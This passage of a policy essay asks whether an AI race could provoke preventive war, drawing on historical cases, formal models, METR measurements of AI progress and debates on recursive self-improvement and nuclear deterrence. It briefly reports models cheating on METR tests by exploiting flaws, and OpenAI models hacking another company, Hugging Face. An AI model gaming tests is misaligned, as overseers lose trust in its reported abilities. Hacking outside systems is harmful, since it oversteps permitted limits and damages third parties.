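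Confidence and low expected costs do not explain why Japan went to war. By those two conditions alone, Japan should have held back like the United States, which was far stronger than its rival and still thought war too costly. Japan differs from all three cases of restraint because its leaders expected to lose the ability to defend themselves if they waited. American leaders expected parity with the Soviet Union and continued superiority over China.

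Fearon's model therefore implies that a desperate government can choose war even when it doubts it will win and expects heavy losses. A government that gives itself a one-in-four chance of victory may still attack if it thinks it will lose almost everything by staying at peace.

This explanation could be made to fit any war by calling every attacker desperate afterwards. It fits Japan without relying on hindsight, because Nagano and Tojo described their fears before the attack. Germany is less clear. Its military leaders expected to be overtaken, but nobody was about to cut off its navy's fuel, and its chancellor didn't think the danger justified starting a great-power war.

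A state also does not start a preventive war just because some people in its government feel desperate. In 1953 the US Air Force chief of staff presented a study warning that the country would soon be in a militarily unmanageable position. If he or General Anderson had been making the decision, the American case might look more like the Japanese one. But the decision belonged to Truman and then Eisenhower, who did not share their view of what waiting would bring.

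The five cases also offer little support for Copeland's claim about a world with two dominant powers. The United States and the Soviet Union were the clearest example of such a world, and they didn't fight. Both wars in the table began when there were several great powers. But five cases can't refute a claim about probabilities, and nuclear weapons are an obvious alternative explanation for the superpowers' restraint.

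If AI follows this pattern, a government that expected to lag behind but remain secure would have good reason to hold back, while one that expected a rival's AI to leave it defenceless might attack even with poor odds of success. Knowing only that a government was behind, we could infer little about which outcome it expected.

### What the statistical studies add

A few famous wars can't show whether governments generally become more likely to attack when they expect to decline. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, studied this question using data on pairs of states. The theory concerns expected power, but most data record the power states already have, so they built a statistical model to forecast each state's future chance of winning a war against the other.

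Bell and Johnson found that when a state's expected future chance of winning rises, the other state in the pair becomes more likely to start a war against it. This supports the basic theory and counts against Organski and Kugler's suggestion that rising states are more likely to attack. But war is rare for most pairs of states, so even when the risk clearly increases, peace can remain by far the most likely outcome. The forecasts also come from a model, and leaders at the time may have expected something quite different.

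Levy argues that statistical studies of power shifts and war, such as Douglas Lemke's 2003 study, should use several measures of power instead of a single index. Different governments worry about different kinds of power. In the mid-1930s, France most feared the growth of the German army, while Britain was preoccupied with German air power. An index that averages military, economic and population figures could easily miss both fears.

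Such an index could also miss sudden jumps. Levy's examples include Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904, the Czech arms sale to Egypt in 1955 and Iraq's nuclear programme. None of these shows up properly in the Correlates of War indicators, a widely used dataset on national power. The indicators would probably miss an AI breakthrough too, because it could alarm a country's rivals without changing the country's population, steel production or number of soldiers.

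### Windows that closed quietly

Nobody has a good count of the windows that states ignored, so we can't reliably estimate how often a window leads to preventive war. Many must have passed without leaving a record of serious debate about war. For example, Britain did not fight the United States when the Americans overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century. Preventive war looks very rare if we count every such shift as a window, but more common if we count only those that frightened leaders enough to discuss an attack.

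The 1930s show that states can let a window close without attacking, even when the threat is real. Britain and France together spent about six times as much on defence as Germany in 1930 and twice as much in 1933, but Germany overtook them in 1935. Hitler made speeches about peace while Germany was weak. Joseph Goebbels, his propaganda minister, said in 1940 that France should have attacked in those early years, and that the Nazis had survived them by keeping their opponents unsure of their aims.

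Levy thinks British leaders held back mainly because they believed the shift in Germany's favour would be temporary. Scott Silverstone adds that in 1936 they feared military action would fail to solve their security problem and would leave Europe with an unstable and illegitimate order. The case is useful because nuclear weapons played no part in the decision. Restraint is not proof of good judgement, however, since Britain and France had to fight a much stronger Germany in 1939.

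The table can't show whether nuclear weapons caused the restraint, because both wars came before 1945 and all three cases of restraint came after it and involved at least one nuclear power. The expected cost of nuclear retaliation may explain the Soviet-American peace, but it explains the 1964 decision poorly, since China did not yet have a bomb. Smaller states have also kept fighting over windows in the nuclear age. In 1956, for example, Israel wanted to act before Egypt could absorb its new Czech weapons.

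Rising states may also avoid starting a shift that would provoke an attack. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* presents a formal model of this possibility. In the model, if a state visibly invests in a large and rapid increase in its power, its adversaries will attack to stop it. The state knows this and doesn't invest, so there is no shift and no war. A historian would see two countries at peace and nothing that resembled a window.

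In the same model, war becomes possible when a state might be able to hide its investment. Its adversaries may then attack on suspicion alone, even if it isn't arming, as happened with Iraq in 2003. The historical record may underrepresent the most visible power shifts, because fear of an attack prevented them. A race to build AI would fit the model's peaceful case only if governments could see what their rivals were doing and stop in time.

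Large, rapid shifts in power are rare. Monteiro and Debs (2018) make this point about economic growth in *An Economic Theory of War*, since growth usually changes the balance between countries slowly. Most of the peaceful shifts in the record were probably too gradual to show what governments would do if a rival's power jumped within a year or two. If AI changed the balance that fast, the frequency of war across ordinary shifts would be a poor guide to the risk.

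Accounts of the wars that did happen are also biased, because leaders who have gone to war have an incentive to say that it was unavoidable and that delay would have been worse. Hitler, for example, justified several of his attacks as ways to prevent later attacks by others. Van Evera still takes windows seriously in this case because Hitler's ideology called mainly for conquest in the east, yet he first turned west while France was vulnerable and the Soviet Union seemed too weak to interfere. This is good evidence that windows shaped the order and timing of his wars, but weaker evidence that they caused the wars, since he intended to conquer territory anyway.

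Van Evera counts some preventive wars as successes, including Japan's war against Russia in 1904, Israel's in 1967 and the American-led war against Iraq in 1991. Bismarck called preventive war "suicide for fear of death", but a government can decide to attack without believing that such wars usually succeed. Japan's leaders in 1941 could look back on their country's victory over Russia, which it had also won by attacking a larger rival before that rival grew stronger.

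## Could rivals measure an AI lead in time?

A government that fears a rival's future strength has to judge how large the coming shift in power will be and whether the rival is working towards it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that preventive war depends on both. The government has no reason to attack if the shift would harm it less than a war would. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how well it can observe its rival's effort. The threat of attack deters a rival that expects to be detected, but if the rival might escape notice, the government may attack on suspicion alone.

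### Attacking on suspicion

A simplified version of the model shows how each side's calculation depends on the other's. Suppose a rival loses 1 by starting a secret weapons programme. If the programme succeeds, the rival gains 5 and the government watching it loses 5. An attack would stop the programme, but the government would lose 2. The rival would lose 3, whether or not it had a programme. The government always attacks if it finds proof of a programme.

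If the government has at least an even chance of finding proof, the rival can't expect to gain from a programme, so it doesn't start one and there is no war. If the chance is only one in five, neither side can settle on a predictable course. A rival that always started a programme would always provoke an attack, but starting one would be pointless if the government always attacked. Instead, the rival starts a programme about 45 percent of the time, and when the government finds no proof, it still attacks about 71 percent of the time. Three in five of those attacks hit a rival that has no programme.

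If the government lost 1 instead of 2 by attacking, four in five of its attacks without proof would be mistakes, because attacking would be worthwhile on weaker suspicion. Debs and Monteiro likewise find in their full model that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming.

Their case is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. American leaders thought a nuclear-armed Iraq would be a grave danger and expected an easy war, so they did not need conclusive evidence. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, although the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq the next month. In early March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that the inspectors had found no sign of a revived programme, and the invasion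 began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no organised effort to restart it.

The inspectors could not settle the matter, because people who expected Iraq to hide its work were not reassured when nobody found any. These people had reason to be suspicious, since inspectors had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear programme was much larger than American intelligence had suspected. But Iraq is not a clean test of the theory, because the American government had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam Hussein and attacked just as the evidence was getting better.

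With AI, the uncertainty is about what companies' efforts will produce. Nobody doubts that American and Chinese companies are trying to build more powerful AI, because they advertise it, whereas American leaders were unsure whether Iraq had a programme at all. The companies invest openly and no government has gone to war to stop them, which by the model's logic suggests that governments don't yet expect a shift worse than a war.

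### Counting computers

To know how far behind it was, a trailing state would have to measure four things, each harder to see than the one before: the leading state's computing power, what its AI models can do, how much its armed forces and economy use them, and how much power it gains as a result.

Computing power is the easiest part of an AI lead to measure. A large AI data centre needs land, cooling equipment and as much electricity as a city, so an outsider can find it in satellite images and estimate its size. Sarah Kreps suggests, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that states could use signs such as energy use to verify each other's AI development without intrusive inspections. Outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a company is using its computers to train a new model or to serve customers.

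Computing power is also an unreliable guide to progress. In the autumn of 2026 METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying internal data from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of AI tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused this acceleration. METR attributed about 80 percent of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this estimate is very uncertain. A rival that tracked only Anthropic's data centres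 could have missed the change.

### Testing what models can do

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to finish tasks, mostly in software, and find the length of task that a model completes half the time. The measure works well only if the tests include enough tasks that the best models fail, and by 2026 such tasks were running out.

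Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and it had often guessed how long people would need for them. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

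The next month METR published values for the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model made by the American company OpenAI, could complete. They ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored cheating, where a model exploits a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. The length of task that models can complete has been doubling about every four months, so that gap represents roughly a year and a half of progress. The range would have been of little use to a government trying to work out how far ahead its rival was.

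Estimates can also change even when the models stay the same. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and new testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, while its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent.

Even an accurate time horizon would be hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much more a government could do with the better one.

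In November, METR tried to keep up with improving models by adding much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warned that the models' abilities were getting harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The new tasks fill a gap, but they are harder to score because someone has to judge the answers. Much of the work that would matter to a government, such as planning a campaign or choosing a line of weapons research, is also hard to score.

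### Models that outsiders can't test

Companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models, though METR may measure them late or skip them. METR also saw data on three unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training the first in July 2026 and the last in September or October. People outside the company learned of METR's findings in November, four months after the first model finished training.

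According to Infobae, Anthropic had published an estimate that its progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, and METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included unreleased models. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. But a rival would care about the trend in the best models, which it couldn't test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump in the spring and otherwise no change in pace.

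Most of the evidence is still secret. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment and removed most of what METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. A company can therefore have a safety reason for keeping its progress secret, even though secrecy makes foreign governments more suspicious.

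Published and private accounts can differ too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, but it added that exceeding two was plausible. The difference is modest, but a foreign intelligence service that found it would have reason to doubt the next figure Anthropic published.

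Governments can spy on AI companies as well as read what they publish. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks leading AI companies are far from ready to stop skilled state hackers from stealing their secrets. A rival's spies might therefore know about an unreleased model long before the public does. But stolen documents would not remove all doubt. METR had the data and could interview the staff, but its researchers and Anthropic's were still very uncertain about how to interpret what they saw.

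Some companies have begun to disclose more. OpenAI published figures on how its models have improved at predicting text during the first stage of training, and called on other companies to do the same (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*). Comparable figures from every company would help rivals track capability, provided they believed the data left out no better models.

### From capability to power

An AI model can't change the balance of power until people use it, and even the companies that build these models find it hard to measure how much they gain from using them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's AI agents could complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate varied greatly with the type of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing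 code for the systems that run finished models.

Naam argues from data of this kind in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests like METR's greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's results support his first claim, but the company chose and scored its own tasks, so its figures aren't directly comparable with METR's. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that its best model made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's overall progress had only about doubled. METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence.

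A foreign government would know much less about how its rival's armed forces used AI. It could count ships or missiles, but satellite photos would reveal little about a model that plans supply routes or finds flaws in enemy software. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors could tell them apart only by closely examining military and economic secrets, which few governments would allow.

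The last step, from use to power, is the hardest to estimate because no one has seen a war between a state with very advanced AI and one without it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks China could follow American AI development closely through espionage and still fail to predict its effects. In 1941 Japan's naval planners could forecast the balance at sea fairly well from the tonnage under construction, because the ships they counted were the weapons they feared. A count of AI chips is a much weaker basis for forecasting who would win a war. If a government's estimate could be wrong by a factor of two at each of the three steps from computing capacity to power, its final estimate could be wrong by a factor of eight in either direction.

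### When doubt restrains and when it provokes

Kreps sees ambiguity as the main danger. She argues that states assume the worst when they can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive. Each then builds up its own forces and begins to fear that waiting will mean facing a stronger enemy. Her example is 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that a faster race to AGI could be safer than a slow one if rivals can see enough of each other's progress to form stable expectations.

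Kreps's argument depends on moderate transparency, with published tests and information about models and computing power that let outsiders follow progress. In 2026, however, development sped up, the best public tests became less reliable, and some of the best models stayed hidden. Kreps also recognises that a state might gain by staying secretive while its rival opens up. Brundage objects more fundamentally, because he thinks competitors that move quickly will cut corners on safety and security, and that the pace itself will make international crises likely.

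The opposite view is that doubt makes governments cautious. In the worked examples based on Fearon's and Powell's models, a state unsure whether a shift would happen would accept much smaller losses to prevent it. Britain's concessions to Hitler while his aims were unclear offer some historical support. Kreps's own example partly fits this view, because none of the crises from 1945 to 1962 led to a preventive war between the superpowers.

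Both views can be right, because they are about different kinds of doubt. A government has a reason to wait if it doubts that the shift is coming, but a reason to act early if it doubts that it will find out in time.

Suppose a government would lose L if the feared shift happened, could remove the danger by attacking at a cost of w, and thinks the shift has a chance q of being real. If it waits, it has a chance r of learning the truth while an attack is still possible. Attacking now costs w. Waiting costs w if the danger is real and the warning arrives in time, L if the danger is real and the warning is late, and nothing if the danger is imaginary. Attacking now is therefore cheaper on average when

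r < (qL − w) / (q(L − w)).

With L = 5, the formula gives these limits:

| Cost of attacking (w) | If the shift is 20 percent likely | If the shift is 50 percent likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never attacks early | Attacks if the chance of timely warning is below 33 percent |
| 1 | Never attacks early | Attacks if it is below 75 percent |
| 0.5 | Attacks if it is below 56 percent | Attacks if it is below 89 percent |

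If an attack would bring the government heavy losses, doubt about the shift is enough to restrain it, even if it expects no warning. If the losses would be small, as they might be with covert sabotage, waiting makes sense only when the government is fairly sure of a timely warning. Poor measurement is therefore more likely to lead to small, deniable attacks than to open war, although a small attack could still escalate.

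The calculation assumes that an attack would end the danger and that leaders weigh the odds calmly. If an attack would only delay the rival, waiting looks better. Leaders who have already suffered a surprise may be less calm and treat an unlikely disaster as if it were probable. They are also likely to assume the worst if they think they could never recover from the shift, or if, as happened with Iraq, they expect their rival to hide its work so well that finding no sign of it would not reassure them.

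### Too fast, too slow or in between

Delaney considers what China would do if the United States were close to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important area. If the advance were very fast, perhaps because of an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms, China might notice too late to respond. If it were slow, China could keep up by copying or stealing each new model, and the United States might never become dominant. An advance lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond while still producing a lead large enough for China to fear.

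Delaney thinks this middle range is likely because AI progress has been fairly steady so far. But a trailing state has to understand what is happening and prepare an attack before the lead becomes unassailable. If the lead becomes unassailable 12 months after progress speeds up, and the state needs eight months to understand the change and three to prepare, it has one month to spare. If the lead becomes unassailable after six months, the state will still be trying to understand the change.

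The acceleration at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how long recognition can take. METR measured it from October 2025 and published its findings in November 2026, about 13 months later. Anthropic had reported some acceleration before then, and a good intelligence service might have detected it sooner. But a government that insisted on independent confirmation would have learned of a 12-month advance only after it was over. Whether the slow case is as harmless as it looks depends on how long a state would keep its lead.

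In the middle range, no obvious event would mark the time to attack. Delaney notes that there is no exact point at which an AI becomes superintelligent, and that what matters is the size of the gap between the two countries. Even the point at which AI starts to speed up its own development is blurred. The leading state could also add computing power in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack.

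Even companies find such lines hard to draw. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. A foreign government with less information would find it even harder to tell when its own limit had been reached.

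Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but the possibility makes it more careful. A trailing state could also begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage to show its limits, leaving time to negotiate before anything worse happened. This would work only if the leading state understood the sabotage as a warning and not as the start of a war.

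A very fast advance could also lead to war. A trailing state that waited for good evidence of one would be too late to attack. Its leaders may realise this beforehand, which would give them a reason to act on the first ambiguous signs, when the advance they feared might not be happening.

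## Would getting there first bring large and lasting power?

A trailing state has good reason to act on early signs of a rival's lead only if that lead would bring a great deal of power and last long enough for the rival to use it. In its boldest form, the claim about AI is that the first state to reach AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage over every rival. The argument has four premises:

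1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. A small lead therefore grows into a large one.
3. The leading state turns its lead into weapons and wealth before its rivals catch up.
4. The weapons and wealth overcome nuclear deterrence.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gave each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion only a 24 percent chance. Weaker conclusions need fewer premises. If only the last premise were false, the leading state might still dominate countries without nuclear weapons.

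Such claims are common in policy debates. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon says that discussions of AGI routinely begin by comparing its likely impact to that of nuclear weapons. His examples include *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang.

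Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND describe a shorter route to dominance, through a single breakthrough rather than a lead that grows over several years. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". His example is a system that exploits weaknesses in an enemy's cyber defences so well that the enemy could not launch a cyberattack in return. But this weapon would prevent only cyber retaliation, so the attacker would still have to worry about nuclear missiles.

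### How much AI research does AI do?

There is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For more than 90 percent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the task under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

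Anthropic used Claude to produce these ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated they were. A constant bias in the ratings could make the 26 percent figure wrong, but it would not by itself explain such a steep rise.

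The index also measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If the tasks Claude led had taken up 26 percent of researchers' time, and Claude now finished them instantly, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast unless AI also sped up the other 74 percent.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is higher than that but still modest. According to the website Globaia's summary of METR's findings, the gain came mainly from AI helping human researchers. On its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

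AI's research skills are improving quickly. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. However, repeating someone else's experiment is much easier than deciding which experiment to run next.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

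If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, each improvement should help to bring about the next. This feedback, often called recursive self-improvement, could either keep accelerating or fade. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out which by multiplying three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises;
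- how much more AI can do when algorithms improve;
- how much research effort rises when AI can do more.

For acceleration to sustain itself without any growth in staff or computing power, the product has to be greater than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent rise in research effort improves algorithms by about 1 percent, because both have roughly tripled each year. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. The loop in which better AI speeds up AI research therefore sustains itself only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least about 15 percent.

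To estimate the actual figure, they compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

With feedback of this strength, AI could still more than double the pace of progress without causing runaway growth. Under the same estimates, each improvement in algorithms would lead to a second one about 0.56 times as large, then a third about 0.32 times as large as the first, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original improvement.

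*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction using a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. If the number is above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. A rival watching the pace of new releases could therefore mistake rapid progress for a runaway process or miss the start of a real one.

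The 9 percent estimate is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, and research needs more than human labour. Both points suggest that the feedback is weaker than the estimate implies. But the estimate averages over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19 percent a point, above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

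A shortage of computing power could slow the feedback. In 2024 OpenAI used an estimated 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a public model. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers might find most of them waiting for chips to test their ideas. A shortage of good data could also slow progress. A METR note (2026) by two of the same authors concludes that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming, so it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

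In the most extreme scenario, AI's abilities would head towards infinity within a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this can't happen unless the time each feedback loop takes quickly approaches zero. If every new model took at least a month to design, train and test, growth could still be faster than exponential, but it could not become infinite in a finite time. A state would not need infinite growth to overtake its rivals, so this claim limits the argument for a decisive lead but doesn't refute it.

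### Would a small lead grow?

Fast progress does not by itself make a lead grow. Suppose two states follow the same path, with one six months behind the other. If the length of the tasks their AI can complete doubles every four months, the leading state's AI can always handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as the other's. The same six-month lead would mean tasks 64 times as long if the doubling time fell to one month, and about 1.4 times as long if it rose to a year.

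If the trailing state stays the same length of time behind, the gap in capability therefore grows only if progress accelerates. If the feedback between AI and research is too weak to sustain itself, and both states' staff and computing power stay the same, progress slows and the gap narrows. But staff and computing power have not stayed the same. A leading state that used its extra income to buy more chips than its rival could widen the gap even with weak feedback.

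The available rankings of public models show fairly small leads. The research institute Stanford HAI (2026) reports ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had 1,449 and 1,424. If these ratings work like those in chess, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61 percent of the time.

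These leads are between companies, and the four highest-rated companies are all American, so OpenAI overtaking Anthropic would not change the balance between the United States and China. The national gap in this ranking is the 54 points between the top American company, Anthropic, and the top Chinese one, Alibaba. That gap is a poor measure of military power, because voters mostly judge how good an answer looks and the ranking leaves out models that companies haven't released.

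Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a lead can last. Once such a model matches what the leader could do a year earlier, every state with enough computers can use it. Stanford HAI found that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3 percent in March 2026, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024. This growth is consistent with the argument for a decisive lead, but the gap is still small on this measure. The gap could be larger in demanding work such as cyberattacks than these scores suggest.

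The leader may also have to pause, which would shorten its lead if its rivals kept going. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September 2026. A developer with fast but poorly understood AI might have to pause more often.

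None of this rules out a sudden change. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if acceleration became self-sustaining, small differences in developers' skill could lead to large differences in power. Small leads in 2026 are evidence that this has not happened yet, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen if the feedback became stronger.

### The delay between invention and use

A state with a large lead in AI would still have to turn it into usable power. Fearon points out that an AI system might design a brilliant way to use drone swarms, but people would still have to build the factories, organise production and train forces. This involves thousands of decisions by people and organisations that have different interests and often hold information they don't want to share. Better AI can't resolve all the conflicts between them, because many are about who should gain and who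 should lose.

Evidence from the economy suggests that the benefits of AI can be slow to arrive. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. They were using ordinary commercial AI, and a government in an arms race might move much faster. But the survey fits Fearon's point that having the technology is different from benefiting from it.

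A delay in turning AGI into weapons does not necessarily shorten the lead. Suppose the leading state reaches AGI 12 months before its rival, and both need another 18 months to turn it into working weapons. The leading state will still have the weapons 12 months earlier. If the rival needed only 10 months for this step, the military lead would fall to four months, and if it needed only six, there would be no lead at all. So the delay helps the trailing state only if it adopts AI faster than the leader or uses the extra time to prepare other defences.

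This is the basis of a fast-follower strategy, in which a state lets its rival pay for the breakthrough and then concentrates on copying and using it. Mitre offers some support for this approach, saying that adopting a military innovation has usually mattered more than inventing it. He thinks widespread use of AGI could change basic features of warfare, such as whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them. The states best prepared for such changes would gain most, whoever made the breakthrough.

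In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares a sprint to invent advanced AI with a marathon to benefit from it. He argues that the benefits will arrive over time and that accidents and disruption will offset some of them. A country that starts later but manages these risks better could eventually overtake the one that started first.

For example, suppose AI brings the leading state 10 units of benefit a year, but accidents cancel 4 of them. Its rival starts two years later, gets the same benefits and loses only 2 units a year because it has learned from the leader's mistakes. By the end of the leader's eighth year, the rival will have gained as much in total, and after that it will be ahead. But these later gains would not help the rival if the leader could use its advantage to defeat it in the first two years. Jackson's argument therefore works well for prosperity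 but only partly for security.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), presents a basic model in which two countries each decide whether to speed up development by doing less to manage the risks. The country that reaches AGI first receives a benefit of A, and the other receives B by adopting the technology later. If A is 10, the second country gets 2 less than the first when B is 8, and 9 less when B is 1. A trailing state that expected to adopt AGI successfully would therefore have much less reason to attack than one that expected to be shut out.

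In the model, exactly one country develops AGI, so it leaves out a follower that builds its own. It also combines several kinds of gain in one number. Abraham and colleagues say the first country might gain new markets, diplomatic leverage, military advantage and influence over technical standards. Only some of these gains would threaten a rival's survival, since a country could lose a lot of export income without becoming easier to invade.

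Cyber weapons may be the main exception to slow adoption, because a state can put new software to use without building factories. Cunningham and colleagues expect any self-sustaining acceleration to come first in areas such as software and mathematics, where computers can check the results. Progress in messier fields could stay slow. A leading state might then get much better at breaking into its rival's networks long before it got better at building ships or missiles.

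Fearon accepts that one side's conventional forces might be much more effective for a time if it could remove every intruder from its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications and sensors, but he doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides could break into each other's systems, he thinks war might become slightly less likely, because neither could be sure that its own equipment would work in a complicated attack. He also expects better surveillance and targeting to favour defenders, since attacking forces have to expose themselves by crossing open ground.

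### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

Before nuclear weapons, a state with far more wealth and soldiers could usually defeat a weaker neighbour that had no strong ally. Nuclear weapons changed this because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but Fearon thinks its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. American superiority in both nuclear and conventional weapons has not even forced North Korea to stop its nuclear programme.

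An economic boom driven by AI would not undo this protection. To do that, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed the other side's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against any that survived. Fearon considers both unlikely.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile missile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. It would depend on thousands of steps involving sensors, missiles, software and people. No government could test the whole operation beforehand, and simulations would rely on assumptions that nobody could check. Fearon does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

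A simple calculation shows why testing matters. If a strike needed 1,000 independent steps to succeed and each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, the strike would succeed 37 percent of the time. If each step had a 99.99 percent chance, it would succeed 90 percent of the time. The attacker would have to know whether each step failed once in a thousand attempts or once in ten thousand, without ever having attempted the operation. Backups for some steps would improve the odds, but some failures would also be linked. For example, one mistaken assumption about where submarines hide could ruin the attack on all of them.

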